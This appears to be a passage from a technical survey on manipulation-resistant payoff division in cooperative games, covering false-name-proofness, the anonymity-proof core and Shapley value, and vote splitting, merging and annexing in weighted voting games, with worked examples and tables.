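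Using a third name can also reduce a player's total value. In a venture with two indispensable partners, each has a raw Banzhaf value of 1/2. A partner who enters as two indispensable companies still receives 1/2 in total, but one who enters as three receives 3/8, so three such companies would gain by merging. The raw Banzhaf value is neither false-name-proof nor merge-proof once players can use three names or form blocs of three.

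### The gain in a unanimity game

Rules that pay out exactly the total can't even achieve neutrality for pairs. Suppose that a venture worth 1 has n indispensable partners and a budget-balanced rule treats symmetric players alike. Each partner receives 1/n. If one of them enters as k identities, all of them indispensable, the venture has n + k − 1 symmetric players and the partner collects k/(n + k − 1). The partner's share has grown by the factor

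$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}=1+\frac{(n-1)(k-1)}{n+k-1}$$

which is greater than 1 whenever n and k are at least 2. As k grows, the factor approaches n, so the partner ends up with almost everything. In a venture with ten partners, a single extra name raises a partner's share by 82 per cent.

The table gives the results for two partners when one of them splits.

| Identities of the partner who splits | Its total under a balanced, symmetric rule | Gain factor | Its raw Banzhaf total | Raw Banzhaf payments to everyone |
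|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.33 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 1.50 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.82 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

In 2005, Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues proved in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* that no false-name-proof rule can both distribute the full value and treat symmetric players alike. Their proof uses the smallest case, with two partners and one extra name. In their example, a job needs three skills, and the agent who has two of them gains by registering each under a separate name.

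Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, derived the general factor and applied the same reasoning to semivalues. In a unanimity game, an identity adds value only when it joins all the others, so a semivalue gives it only the weight on that case. Entering as k identities is profitable if each identity's weight is more than 1/k of the original weight. When one of two partners splits into k identities, the Shapley weight falls from 1/2 to 1/(k + 1), which never removes the gain from splitting, while the raw Banzhaf weight falls to 1/2ᵏ, which always does.

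Charging for each additional name limits how many names a partner would use. Under the Shapley value, if the other n − 1 partners use one name each, a partner who already has k names gains (n − 1)/[(n + k − 1)(n + k)] of the venture's worth from one more. With two partners, the second name adds 1/6 of the venture's worth, the third 1/12 and the fourth 1/20. If each extra name cost 0.06 of that worth, a partner would stop at three. To remove the gain completely, the organiser would have to make a name cost at least a sixth of the venture's worth, which would also keep out honest small partners.

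The argument so far depends on equal treatment, but if a rule must be neutral to both merging and splitting, the conflict remains even when the rule can favour some names over others. The three-partner calculation above used the dummy condition only to show that two partners receive 1 between them. A budget-balanced rule gives them 1 by definition, so the same three equations hold. Adding them gives 4(a + b + c) = 3, so the three partners together would have to receive 3/4, while budget balance requires them to receive 1.

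### Four versions of the impossibility

*Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005; journal version 2012) and *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (van den Brink, 2012) also prove impossibility results of this kind. The four theorems concern different manipulations and make different assumptions about the rule.

| Theorem | List of players | Conditions that no rule can meet together |
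|---|---|---|
| Yokoo and colleagues | Variable | Budget balance, equal treatment of symmetric players, false-name-proofness |
| Knudsen and Østerdal | Variable | Budget balance, indifference to players' names, merge-proofness, false-name-proofness |
| van den Brink | Fixed | Budget balance, nothing for a player who adds nothing, neutrality to collusion |
| Burnat and Davidson | Variable | Payments equal to the Shapley value of the reported game, false-name-proofness |

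Burnat and Davidson's theorem follows from that of Yokoo and colleagues, because the Shapley value is budget-balanced and treats symmetric players alike. It holds even when every coalition is worth either 0 or 1 and extra members never reduce a coalition's worth.

Knudsen and Østerdal assume more about manipulation, because they require their rule to resist merging as well as splitting. But their proof doesn't use unanimity games, and it works for games in which every player can earn something alone. In one such game, A and B can each earn 1 alone and C can earn 2. A and B can earn 4 together, either of them can earn 3 with C, and all three can earn 6.

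If A and B merge, the bloc can earn 4 alone, C can earn 2 alone, and the bloc and C can earn 6 together. The same two-player game arises if three identical players each add 2 to any group and two of them merge. Those players would receive 2 each before merging, so a bloc of two must receive 4. A and B therefore receive 2 each in the original game, and so does C.

If B and C merge instead, the bloc can earn 3, A can earn 1, and both together can earn 6. The same game arises when three of four identical players merge, if groups of one, two, three and four earn 1, 2, 3 and 6. Each of those four players would receive 1.5, so a value that merging cannot change must give 4.5 to the bloc of three. B and C received only 4 separately, so they gain by merging.

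This matters because false-name-proofness alone is possible in some games where all players earn something on their own. Knudsen and Østerdal construct a false-name-proof rule for such games when players add more to larger groups. Players join in order of how much the whole group would lose without them, smallest loss first, and each receives what it adds, averaged over the possible orders when players tie. Suppose two partners can earn 1 each on their own and 10 together. They tie, so each receives 5. If one enters as two companies that can earn 0.5 each, the group would lose 8.5 without one of the companies and 9 without the other partner. The other partner therefore joins last and receives 9, and the two companies receive 1 between them.

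The rule prevents splitting by being extremely sensitive to small differences in what players could earn alone. If one partner could earn 1.1 alone instead of 1, it would receive 9 and the other partner 1. Knudsen and Østerdal also mention a simpler candidate, which shares the total among the players who earn most alone. It fails in a unanimity game, where no player earns anything alone, so all tie and splitting is as profitable as before.

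Stability conflicts with these aims too. An allocation is in the core if every coalition receives at least what it could earn by itself. Knudsen and Østerdal proved that a rule that ignores names and picks a core allocation whenever one exists is neither merge-proof nor false-name-proof. If A can earn 1 with either B or C, the core gives A everything, but B and C can raise their total from 0 to 1/2 by merging. In games where players add at least as much to larger groups as to smaller ones, the most equal core allocation is merge-proof, but the Shapley value isn't. When groups of one, two, three and four identical players can earn 1, 3, 6 and 9, two of them receive 4.5 in total under the Shapley value but 4.67 if they merge.

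### Collusion among a fixed list of players

Van den Brink's theorem concerns players who collude but remain in the game, and it requires that a player who adds nothing receives nothing. Without that condition, an organiser could divide the total by fixed percentages and ignore everything else about the game. Van den Brink had shown in 2009 that, among rules that respond linearly to the worths of coalitions, fixed-percentage rules are the only budget-balanced ones that are neutral to collusion.

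Cho and Ju restrict collusion by assuming that players belong to a connected network and that only connected groups can agree to bring in one another's resources. They found that budget balance, neutrality and the condition on players who add nothing are compatible if and only if the network has no cycles. For three players who are all linked to one another, their proof leads to the same contradiction as the three-partner calculation, with payments of 3/4 where the total is 1. Park and Ju (2016) found that the same no-cycles condition applies to agreements to act as a single player when the worth of a coalition also depends on the network.

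In a network without cycles, the organiser can choose one player as the root and pay each player what its branch can earn, minus what the smaller branches beyond it can earn. In a chain A–B–C where all three partners are needed to earn anything, the root receives everything. Averaging over the three roots gives each partner 1/3. If B and C agree that either can bring in the other, B's average rises to 2/3 and C's falls to 0, so the pair's total stays at 2/3.

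Van den Brink (2009) points out in *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes* that this averaging rule, known as the average tree solution, combines budget balance with neutrality. But it doesn't prevent false names. Two linked partners receive 1/2 each, and a partner who enters as two linked companies adds another possible root and collects 2/3. Preventing this requires some way to keep a new name from becoming a new player. Yokoo and colleagues pay for skills instead of agents, which removes the gain from false names but can reward an agent for hiding a skill. Burnat and Davidson pay for clusters of similar data.

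### Shifting worth inside a coalition

One recent theorem seems to conflict with these results. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, proved that, except in two-player games, the Shapley value is the only budget-balanced and symmetric rule that gives nothing to players who add nothing and resists two forms of group manipulation. A group must not gain by lowering its own worth while the worth of every other coalition stays the same. It must also not gain by shifting worth among its own subgroups, a property they call reallocation-proofness. These two conditions replace Shapley's additivity condition. The nucleolus, which favours the worst-treated coalition, meets every condition except reallocation-proofness.

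In their example, a company divides credit for its customers among search, display and email advertising. Email alone scores −10, because people regard it as spam, but it scores 40 with search and 1 with display, and all three services together score 54. Suppose the managers of search and email take the 12 points of their joint score that came from follow-up emails after searches and credit them to email alone. Email then scores 2 alone and 13 with display, but it still scores 40 with search, and all three together still score 54.

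Under the Shapley value, email gains 6 points because it arrives before search in half of all orders and now adds 12 more in those orders. Search loses 6 because it adds 12 less whenever it arrives after email. Display adds the same amount as before to every group, so its value does not change. In general, if a group shifts worth internally, outsiders' marginal contributions do not change, so neither do their Shapley values. The total also stays the same, so the group's combined share does not change.

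This works only if outsiders' contributions stay the same. If the managers of email and search raise email's own score to 2 but leave the score for email and display together at 1, display appears to add 12 less when it joins email. Email's Shapley value then rises by 4, while search and display lose 2 each, so the two managers together gain 2 points, which display loses.

Splitting is a different manipulation because it changes the list of players, so the Shapley value can be immune to every internal shift of credit and still reward false names. In the two-partner venture, a partner that splits into two indispensable companies receives 1/3 for each. If the partner credits 0.3 of the venture's worth to the first company alone, in the same way as the managers did, the first company gains 0.15 and the second loses 0.15. The partner still receives 2/3, as reallocation-proofness requires. It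 would have received 1/2 under one name, but reallocation-proofness doesn't apply to that comparison because the two games have different players.

Basteck and Huettner also considered a stronger condition that covers shifts affecting outsiders' contributions, such as the one that took 2 points from display. Except in two-player games, the only budget-balanced and symmetric rule that meets it is equal division. That rule is even easier to exploit with false names than the Shapley value, which gives nothing to a name that contributes nothing. A member of a group of n can raise its share from 1/n to 2/(n + 1) by registering a second name that contributes nothing.

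## False names, collusion and hidden skills, 2005 to 2008

The impossibility theorems in the previous section apply to rules that use only the worth of each group of players. A rule that also used the skills each player brings could do better. In 2005, Yokoo and colleagues built a model that includes these skills and used it to look for a division that nobody can exploit by splitting, merging or hiding skills.

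The problem was familiar from auctions. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) had found that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction is not false-name-proof. Honest bidding is the best strategy if everyone has one identity, but a bidder can sometimes gain by bidding under several e-mail addresses.

### Worth defined over skills

The coalitional game between agents does not always show whether an agent would gain by using false names. Suppose agent 1 has skill a and agent 2 has skills b and c. One venture needs all three skills, and another needs a together with either b or c. In both, neither agent can earn anything alone and the two together earn 1, so the game between them is the same and the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2. But if agent 2 registers b and c under separate names, its total rises to 2/3 in the first venture and falls to 1/3 in the second.

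Yokoo and colleagues define worth over sets of skills, where a skill can be any ability or resource. T is the set of all possible skills, and v(S) is the worth of any subset S of T. A group of agents is worth whatever its members' combined skills are worth, and adding skills never reduces that worth. An organiser, called the mechanism designer, knows T and v but not how many agents there are or which skills each one has. The agents declare their skills, and the designer divides the worth of the declared skills among them.

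Yokoo and colleagues assume that no two agents have the same skill and that agents cannot claim skills they lack. This leaves three basic manipulations: hiding skills, dividing them among false names, and colluding, in which several agents declare their skills under one identity. Agents can also combine these. For example, if one agent has skills a and b and another has c, they can register one identity with a and another with b and c. The first agent has then split its skills between two identities and merged the second with the other agent. They proved that if a group registers any number of identities with non-overlapping parts of its members' skills, the result is always a combination of the three basic manipulations.

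### Paying for skills instead of identities

The designer can treat each declared skill as a player, calculate its Shapley value and pay each agent the total for its skills. Agents then gain nothing by splitting their skills among false names or colluding, because the calculation depends only on which skills they declare, not on who declares them. This works for any division rule, not just the Shapley value.

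In the first venture, each skill receives 1/3, so agent 2 receives 2/3 whether or not it uses a second name. The designer in effect gives agent 2 in advance what it could have gained by splitting. This breaks equal treatment of agents, since the two are interchangeable in the two-agent game but agent 2 receives twice as much as the other.

The second venture has the same structure as the voting game [51; 50, 49, 1], so a receives 2/3, and b and c receive 1/6 each. Agent 2 therefore receives 1/3 for b and c. If it declares only b, the designer sees a venture with two indispensable skills and pays 1/2 for each. Agent 2 gains 1/6 by hiding c, and agent 1 loses the same amount.

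Skills b and c are substitutes, and paying for them separately makes them compete even when one agent owns both. The owner can end this competition by hiding one skill, much as a monopolist raises its price by limiting supply. Two agents who owned b and c separately could do the same by agreeing to declare only b and share the payment of 1/2.

In this example hiding c only moves money, because c was redundant. Hiding a skill can also destroy value. Suppose the venture earns 1.1 with all three skills and 1 with a and just one of the others. The Shapley value then gives b and c 0.2 each, so agent 2 still prefers to hide c and collect 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the venture earns 0.1 less.

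### The anonymity-proof core

Yokoo and colleagues then listed six conditions for a division that prevents all three manipulations:

1. An agent's payment depends on its skills and on how the other skills are distributed, but not on anyone's name.
2. Every group of agents receives at least what its skills could earn on their own.
3. The payments add up to the worth of all the declared skills.
4. An agent never gains by hiding skills.
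5. An agent never gains by dividing its skills among several identities.
6. A group never gains by declaring its skills under one identity.

The fifth and sixth conditions together mean that a group receives the same total whether it appears as one agent or several. If all the agents except one merge, their total does not change, so by the third condition the remaining agent's payment does not change either. That payment therefore depends only on the agent's own skills and the combined skills of everyone else. The agent can also split into identities with one skill each without changing its total. Each skill therefore has a price that depends only on the full set of declared skills, and an agent receives the sum of its skills' prices.

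The second condition requires these prices to form a core division of the game between skills. A rule therefore meets all six conditions exactly when it selects a core division for every set of declared skills and no agent can gain by hiding skills. Yokoo and colleagues call the set of these rules the anonymity-proof core.

Four of the conditions closely resemble those that Knudsen and Østerdal proved incompatible. Their theorem does not apply to a rule based on skills, because such a rule can pay two agents differently even if swapping them would leave the game between agents unchanged.

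In the second venture, when all three skills are declared, the only division in the core gives everything to a. If b received anything, a and c could do better on their own, and if c received anything, a and b could. When the agents declare only a and b, any division between the two is in the core, so the designer can again give everything to a. Agent 2 then has no reason to hide c, because it receives nothing either way. An honest agent who has only b also receives nothing, although a would be worthless without b.

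Sometimes no choice of core divisions works, even though every set of skills has a core division. Suppose there are two left gloves and two right gloves, and each matched pair is worth 1.

- If the agents declare two left gloves and one right glove, the only core division gives everything to the right glove. An agent with both left gloves receives nothing, so it must also receive nothing after hiding one of them. When there is only one glove of each kind, the left one must therefore receive 0.
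- If the agents declare one left glove and two right gloves, the same argument shows that in a single pair the right glove must receive 0.

The pair is worth 1, so the designer cannot meet both requirements. Yokoo and colleagues proved that this can happen with four skills but not with three. It does not happen if each skill always adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one.

Their relaxed version, the least anonymity-proof core, allows every group to receive slightly less than it could earn alone and makes the permitted shortfall as small as possible. It always exists, because with a large enough shortfall some division will prevent hiding. For the gloves, the smallest shortfall that works is 1/4. A single pair then splits its worth equally, and with two left gloves and one right glove, each left glove receives 1/4 and the right one 1/2. An agent with both left gloves therefore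 receives 1/2 whether or not it hides one. The relaxed version still prevents manipulation, but it no longer ensures that every group wants to stay. The owners of the right glove and one left glove receive only 3/4 together and could earn 1 by leaving.

### The size of the designer's table

The designer does not know in advance which skills the agents will declare, so an anonymity-proof rule must specify a division for every set they might declare. With n possible skills there are 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, or 32,767 for 15 skills.

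Ohta, Iwasaki and colleagues (2006), in *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, shortened the table by storing divisions only for sets of skills with synergy, which earn more together than their parts do separately, and for unions of such sets that overlap. For example, if the pairs a–b, b–c and d–e have synergy, the designer can price a, b and c as one group and d and e as another. For such a case with five skills, Walle and Kwong count 75 entries in the full table and 9 in the short one in their lecture slides, *Cooperative games in open anonymous environments*. In a simulation with 15 skills and 100 random sets with synergy, the short table covered about 3,400 sets, roughly a tenth of the total. In the worst case, it still grows exponentially.

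The same representation led to an anonymity-proof version of the nucleolus. This version always exists, is unique, and is in the anonymity-proof core whenever that core isn't empty.

### The anonymity-proof Shapley value

Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, found a rule that needs no such table. The designer calculates the Shapley value of each skill once, as if the agents had declared every possible skill. These values become fixed weights. When the agents declare a set S, the designer divides its worth in proportion to the weights of the skills in S, so skill s receives

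$$\pi(s,S)=v(S)\,\frac{\varphi_s(T)}{\sum_{t\in S}\varphi_t(T)}$$

where φₛ(T) is the Shapley value of s among all the skills in T.

In the second venture, the weights of a, b and c are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If agent 2 declares both its skills, it receives 1/3, as before. If it hides c, the weights of a and b are in the ratio 4 to 1, so it receives only 1/5.

An agent never gains by hiding skills under this rule. Hiding reduces the agent's weight while the others' weight stays the same, so the agent's share of the total cannot rise. The total cannot rise either, because fewer skills never earn more. Splitting and merging have no effect because the weights add up. The rule is a form of proportional division that uses the Shapley value as the common unit ventures usually lack.

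The table shows what agent 2 receives in the second venture under each rule.

| Rule | Declares b and c | Declares them under two names | Hides c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value paid to identities | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value paid to skills | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Anonymity-proof core | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymity-proof Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

The rule always exists and pays out exactly the total, but it keeps Shapley's other axioms only in weaker forms. Ohta and colleagues showed that this is unavoidable. Suppose a venture earns 1 if it has skills a and b, or c and d, and that a skill that adds nothing to the declared set must receive nothing. When the agents declare a, b and d, skill d adds nothing, so a and b together receive 1. An agent with a, b and c could collect that 1 by hiding c. To deter this, the rule must pay a, b and c at least 1 together when the agents declare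 all four skills. The same is true of any three of the four skills. Adding the four requirements counts each skill three times, so the payments must total at least 4/3, but the venture earns only 1.

They therefore require only that a skill receive nothing if it adds nothing to any set of possible skills. Likewise, two skills must receive equal shares only if they are interchangeable within the whole of T, and additivity applies only when the agents declare every skill. In the venture above, all four skills have the same weight, so when the agents declare a, b and d, each declared skill receives 1/3, even though d is useless without c.

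To single out one rule, they added a condition on how payments change when skills are missing. Some payments may have to rise. For example, if any two of three skills earn as much as all three, then when one is missing, the other two must share what three shared before. The condition requires the largest proportional increase to be as small as possible, so all the remaining payments must change by the same factor. The anonymity-proof Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies both this condition and the weakened axioms.

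Computing the anonymity-proof Shapley value takes about as much work as computing the ordinary Shapley value, and the designer stores one number per skill. Finding a division in the anonymity-proof core requires solving a linear program whose size grows as n·2ⁿ, where n is the number of skills. With 15 skills, that is about 490,000 variables.

Ohta and colleagues also measured how far the new rule departs from the ordinary Shapley value of the skills that agents declare. In random games with 3 to 12 skills, about a tenth of the worth went to different skills on average. Rules that pay skills in a fixed order of priority also prevent hiding, but they departed further from the Shapley value.

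The anonymity-proof Shapley value gives up the second of the six conditions, so a group may do better by leaving. In the second venture, a and b receive 5/6 between them but could earn 1 without c. The value also depends on which skills the designer lists as possible. If nobody has c but the list includes it, an agent with b receives 1/5 instead of 1/2, because the weights are set as if a competitor with c existed. If the list has k interchangeable skills and only one is present, the agent who has it receives 1/(k² + 1), or 1/82 when k is nine. For the core, if the designer applies the ordinary core to the skills that are present, an overlong list only adds work. But preventing agents from hiding skills links the divisions for all possible sets of skills, so the list can affect the result there too.

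### What the model takes for granted

The assumption that agents cannot claim skills they lack is essential. Yokoo and colleagues justify it by saying that the lie would come out when the agent had to use the skill. This is less convincing for redundant skills. In the second venture, an agent who has only b could also claim c and raise its payment under the anonymity-proof Shapley value from 1/5 to 1/3. The venture needs only one of the two skills, so the agent might never have to use c. Any rule that never pays an agent less for declaring more skills is vulnerable to invented skills, unless the designer can test every claim.

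Yokoo and colleagues assume that every skill is unique, which rules out a similar trick where an agent declares several copies of one skill. They left this case to later work. It matters for resources such as data, which are very easy to copy and for which Burnat and Davidson propose paying per cluster of similar items.

Finally, the designer must know what every combination of skills is worth. Dütting, Henzinger and Weber (2009), in *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically*, applied the anonymity-proof Shapley value to a seller who pays people for recommending a product. Each recommender has one or more arguments for buying it, and some would earn more under the ordinary Shapley value by withholding arguments. The anonymity-proof value removes that incentive, but the worth of the arguments depends on the seller's profit margin and on how much each argument raises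 the chance of a sale, and only the seller knows these figures. They proved that no pricing method can give the seller a reason to report them honestly, since a seller who understates the gain from recommendations keeps more of it.

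## Gains and losses from splitting, merging and annexing votes, 2008 to 2021

Overstating one's weight in a voting game is the counterpart of inventing skills, and it can raise a player's power index. Suppose an organisation divides a fund among players A, B and C by the Shapley–Shubik index in [51; 50, 49, 1], so that C, with one vote, receives 1/6. If C claims two votes, B and C together reach the quota of 51, any two players can win, and C's share doubles to 1/3.

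### Overstated weights

A player is pivotal for a coalition of the others if the coalition falls short of the quota by no more than the player's weight. If the quota is fixed, reporting a larger weight can make the player pivotal for more coalitions without losing any for which it was already pivotal. The same holds if the quota is a fixed share of the total weight. When a player adds d to its reported weight, the quota rises by no more than d. A coalition that lost without the player still loses, because its weight is unchanged and the quota is higher. A coalition that won with the player still wins, because its weight rises by d. So exaggerating its weight never lowers a player's Shapley–Shubik or raw Banzhaf index.

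A player can still gain by exaggerating its votes when the quota is a percentage, though it may have to exaggerate more. If the quota is 51 per cent of the reported votes, C must claim four votes instead of two to get 1/3 of the fund. If it claims 104, it can win alone and the others cannot win without it, so it collects the whole fund. With the quota fixed at 51 votes, C can never get more than 2/3, because A and B can always win together.

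A player's normalised Banzhaf index can fall when it exaggerates its votes. In [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], one of the games that illustrated the donation paradox, the largest player's index is 0.478. If it claims seven votes, it is pivotal for 38 coalitions of the others instead of 33, but each single-vote player's count rises from 1 to 4, and the largest player's index drops to 0.452. This gives little protection against exaggeration, since the same player would become a dictator by claiming 11 votes. It also gives a player that really has seven votes a reason to declare only six.

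An organiser therefore has to verify weights, for example by counting ballots or holding deposits, and the results below assume that it does. But even a verified count does not show whether one member holds votes under two names.

### Two names instead of one

Bachrach and Elkind's *Divide and Conquer* (2008) began the systematic study of how much a player in a weighted voting game can gain or lose by splitting its votes. Aziz and colleagues extended this work to the normalised Banzhaf index and to merging and annexing.

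Under the Shapley–Shubik index, a player in [6; 2, 2, 2] gains power by splitting into two players with one vote each, but loses power if the quota is 5 and breaks even if it is 4. The result depends on how late the player's votes tend to come in the order in which players join a coalition, and on whether the coalition needs both new players to win.

Put the other n − 1 players in a random order. This leaves n places where the splitting player can join, from the very front to the very back, and under one name it is equally likely to take each of them. It is pivotal in a place if the players ahead fall short of the quota by no more than its weight. With two names, the effect on the player's index depends on the shortfall in each such place:

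- If it takes both names to cover the shortfall, the name that arrives later is pivotal. The later of two names tends to be near the back, and it lands in place j with probability 2j/(n(n + 1)) instead of 1/n. The place therefore contributes 2j/(n + 1) times as much to the index as before.
- If either name can cover the shortfall alone, the name that arrives earlier is pivotal. By the same reasoning in reverse, the factor is 2(n + 1 − j)/(n + 1).
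- If only the larger name can cover it alone, that name is pivotal whenever it lands there. This has probability 1/n, so nothing changes.

With a quota of 6 or 5, a player in the example is pivotal only in the last of the three places. The factor is 3/2 at a quota of 6, where the coalition needs both of the player's votes, and 1/2 at a quota of 5, where it needs only one. At a quota of 4, the player is pivotal in the middle place and the factor is 1.

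Splitting thus raises a player's index when the player's votes usually come late and the coalition needs all of them. Small players can gain as well as large ones. In one of Bachrach and Elkind's examples, [11; 8, 8, 2, 1], the player with two votes is pivotal only when it joins third of four, after one of the large players and the single-vote player. The coalition then needs both votes, so splitting them multiplies the player's index by 6/5, from 1/6 to 1/5.

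Splitting can also lower one index and raise the other in the same game. In [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], the largest player is pivotal in the fourth place, where the coalition needs both its votes, and in the fifth, where it needs only one. Splitting multiplies the contributions of these places to its Shapley–Shubik index by 4/3 and 1/3 respectively, so the index falls from 2/5 to 1/3. Its normalised Banzhaf index, however, rises from 5/17, or 0.294, to 1/3. A split in two never changes the player's raw Banzhaf total, here 5/16, but each other player's raw index falls from 3/16 to 5/32, which enlarges the splitter's share. The player would therefore gain from splitting if payments followed the normalised Banzhaf index, but lose if they followed the Shapley–Shubik index.

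### How much a split can gain or lose

Splitting votes between two names multiplies a player's Shapley–Shubik index by at most 2n/(n + 1) and at least 2/(n + 1), since all the factors above lie between these limits. Bachrach and Elkind proved both limits by counting the orders in which players can arrive. The three-player example reaches them: the index rises by half at a quota of 6 and falls by half at a quota of 5. When n players have two votes each, a quota of 2n produces the largest possible gain and a quota of 2n − 1 the largest possible loss. The later journal article by Aziz and colleagues misprints the second limit as (n + 1)/2 in its theorem, but the proof gives 2/(n + 1).

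Splitting into two names can at most double a player's normalised Banzhaf index. The two names' combined raw index equals the player's original one, and there are twice as many coalitions, so together the names are pivotal for exactly twice as many coalitions as the player was. The other players' counts never fall, since any coalition for which another player was pivotal has a counterpart with both names in place of the splitter. The splitter's share of the total can therefore at most double. In the game [100; 2, 1, ..., 1], with 99 single-vote players, splitting raises the largest player's normalised index from 0.0102 to 0.0198, a factor of 1.94.

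A splitter can lose, however, because the other players' counts can rise. Each coalition for which another player was pivotal can turn into as many as four, since each of the two names may be in it or not. New coalitions containing exactly one of the names can also arise, but that name is itself pivotal if it joins last, so their number cannot exceed the splitter's own new count. Aziz and colleagues use these limits to show that the splitter keeps at least 1/n of its normalised index.

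They do not know whether a loss that large is possible. Their worst example is a dictator who splits in half. Suppose a player has 200 votes, 99 others have one each, and the quota is 150. The large player decides everything, so its index is 1. If it splits into two names with 100 votes each, a name needs either the other name or 50 one-vote players to win, so the one-vote players are now sometimes pivotal. The two names have a combined normalised Banzhaf index of 0.20 and a combined Shapley–Shubik index of 0.505.

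Splitting can also involve more than two names, and Aziz and colleagues left the limits for that case open. Lasisi (2013), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effects of Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, a dissertation supervised by Vicki Allan, found them for the Shapley–Shubik index. If a player scatters k names at random among the n places, the chance that at least one of them lands in a given place is k/(n + k − 1), compared with 1/n for a single name. A name can be pivotal only in a place where the whole player would have been. In the other direction, one of the names is certain to be pivotal if all k land in such a place together. These two facts give

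$$\frac{k}{\binom{n+k-1}{k-1}}\;\le\;\frac{\text{index after the split}}{\text{index before the split}}\;\le\;\frac{nk}{n+k-1}.$$

A partner who splits their votes in a unanimity game gains by a factor equal to the upper limit, so splitting gains no more in any other weighted voting game. The table shows how quickly the gap between the limits grows.

| Names used | 3 players, largest factor | 3 players, smallest factor | 10 players, largest factor | 10 players, smallest factor |
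|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 0.30 | 2.50 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 0.14 | 3.57 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.045 | 5.26 | 0.00011 |

Both limits can be reached with the same players. Suppose three players have ten votes each and one of them splits into ten names. If the quota is 30, the splitter's index rises from 1/3 to 5/6. If the quota is 21, all three players are still needed before the split, but afterwards the other two need only one of the ten names to reach the quota. One of the names is then pivotal only if both other players arrive before all ten names, so the splitter's index falls from 1/3 to 1/66.

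A player can therefore gain by splitting into a few names and lose by splitting into many. Bachrach and Elkind give the example [6; 5, 5], where each player has power 1/2. If one player splits into two names, with any whole numbers of votes, all three names are equally powerful and the splitter has 2/3. If it splits into five names with one vote each, the other player is pivotal unless it arrives first, so the splitter has only 1/6.

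### Merging and annexing

Bachrach and Elkind observe that every harmful split is a profitable merger in reverse, so the limits on splitting also limit mergers. When two players in a body of m merge, the bloc's Shapley–Shubik index is at most m/2 times their combined index and at least m/(2(m − 1)) times. In [51; 50, 49, 1], the players with 49 votes and 1 vote raise their total from 1/3 to 1/2 by merging, the largest gain possible in a body of three. Merging can greatly increase a pair's total index in a large body, but it can never reduce it by more than half.

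The members of a bloc have to agree on how to divide a gain, but an annexer keeps all of it. Felsenthal and Machover proved in 1998 that annexing never lowers a player's Shapley–Shubik index. If the annexer is pivotal in an order of arrival, it stays pivotal when the annexed player is removed and that player's votes go to the annexer. The players ahead of the annexer still fall short of the quota, because they have gained no votes, and the annexer still completes the coalition, because it now brings any votes they lost. Each shorter order comes from the same number of original orders, so the share of orders in which the annexer is pivotal cannot fall. Aziz and colleagues use a similar argument to show that annexing a heavier player is always at least as good as annexing a lighter one.

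A player can lower its own normalised Banzhaf index by annexing another player, as in the bloc paradox. Splitting a player in two can at most double its normalised index, so a bloc of two players always has at least half of their combined index. The annexer therefore never loses more than half of its own index, and it loses nothing if the annexed player is at least as heavy as itself.

Aziz and colleagues also discovered what they call the annexation non-monotonicity paradox. In [9; 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], a three-vote player has a normalised Banzhaf index of 0.286 and can annex either the other three-vote player or the two-vote player.

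| What the first player does | Resulting game | Coalitions for which it is pivotal | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | [9; 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1] | 8 of 32 | 0.286 | 0.35 |
| Annexes the player with 3 votes | [9; 6, 2, 1, 1, 1] | 8 of 16 | 0.400 | 0.50 |
| Annexes the player with 2 votes | [9; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1] | 7 of 16 | 0.412 | 0.45 |

The annexer is pivotal in one more coalition after the larger acquisition, but its normalised index is higher after the smaller one. This is because the remaining players are pivotal 12 times after the larger acquisition and only 10 times after the smaller.

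These comparisons leave out what an annexer must pay for the votes. Lasisi points out that players will want compensation for giving up their weight, and that annexing can also help players who take no part. In one of his examples, fifteen players are all indispensable and one annexes ten others. Its index rises from 1/15 to 1/5, but so does the index of each of the four remaining players. The annexed players had a combined index of 10/15 and the annexer gained only 2/15, so it could not have fully compensated them. If an annexer must match the annexed players' old shares, it profits only where a voluntary merger would.

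### Simulated voting games

The limits describe extreme cases, so two groups of researchers generated random games to see what happens in ordinary ones. Aziz and colleagues gave each game between 5 and 24 players, drew the players' weights from normal distributions with a mean of 200 and standard deviations from 5 to 50, and set the quota at random between zero and the total weight. They then tried every whole-number split of one player's votes between two names and estimated the indices to within 0.001 by sampling. They counted a split as profitable only if the gain was more than twice that margin.

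A profitable split existed in more than 95.5 per cent of games under the Shapley–Shubik index and more than 92.5 per cent under the normalised Banzhaf index, for every number of players and every spread of weights. Most splits were harmful, however. Under Shapley–Shubik, fewer than 40 per cent of splits were profitable in every setting, and more than 70 per cent were harmful in most settings. Under the normalised Banzhaf index, about 40 per cent were typically profitable. These shares ranged from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent in individual games. A player who can calculate the results will therefore nearly always find a profitable split, but a split chosen blindly will probably reduce the player's power.

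These games are unlike most real bodies because the quota can be anywhere up to the total weight. In about half of them it is less than half of the total, so two opposing groups could both win. Lasisi avoided this by setting quotas between half and all of the total. His games had 10 to 20 players, with weights from normal, uniform or Poisson distributions. In each of 100 games per distribution, one player divided its votes among three to seven names, choosing the best of a random tenth of the possible splits. He also tested the Deegan–Packel index, which counts only winning coalitions that need every member to win. The table shows in how many of the 100 games the chosen split was profitable.

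| Distribution of weights | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf | Deegan–Packel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 43 | 78 | 100 |
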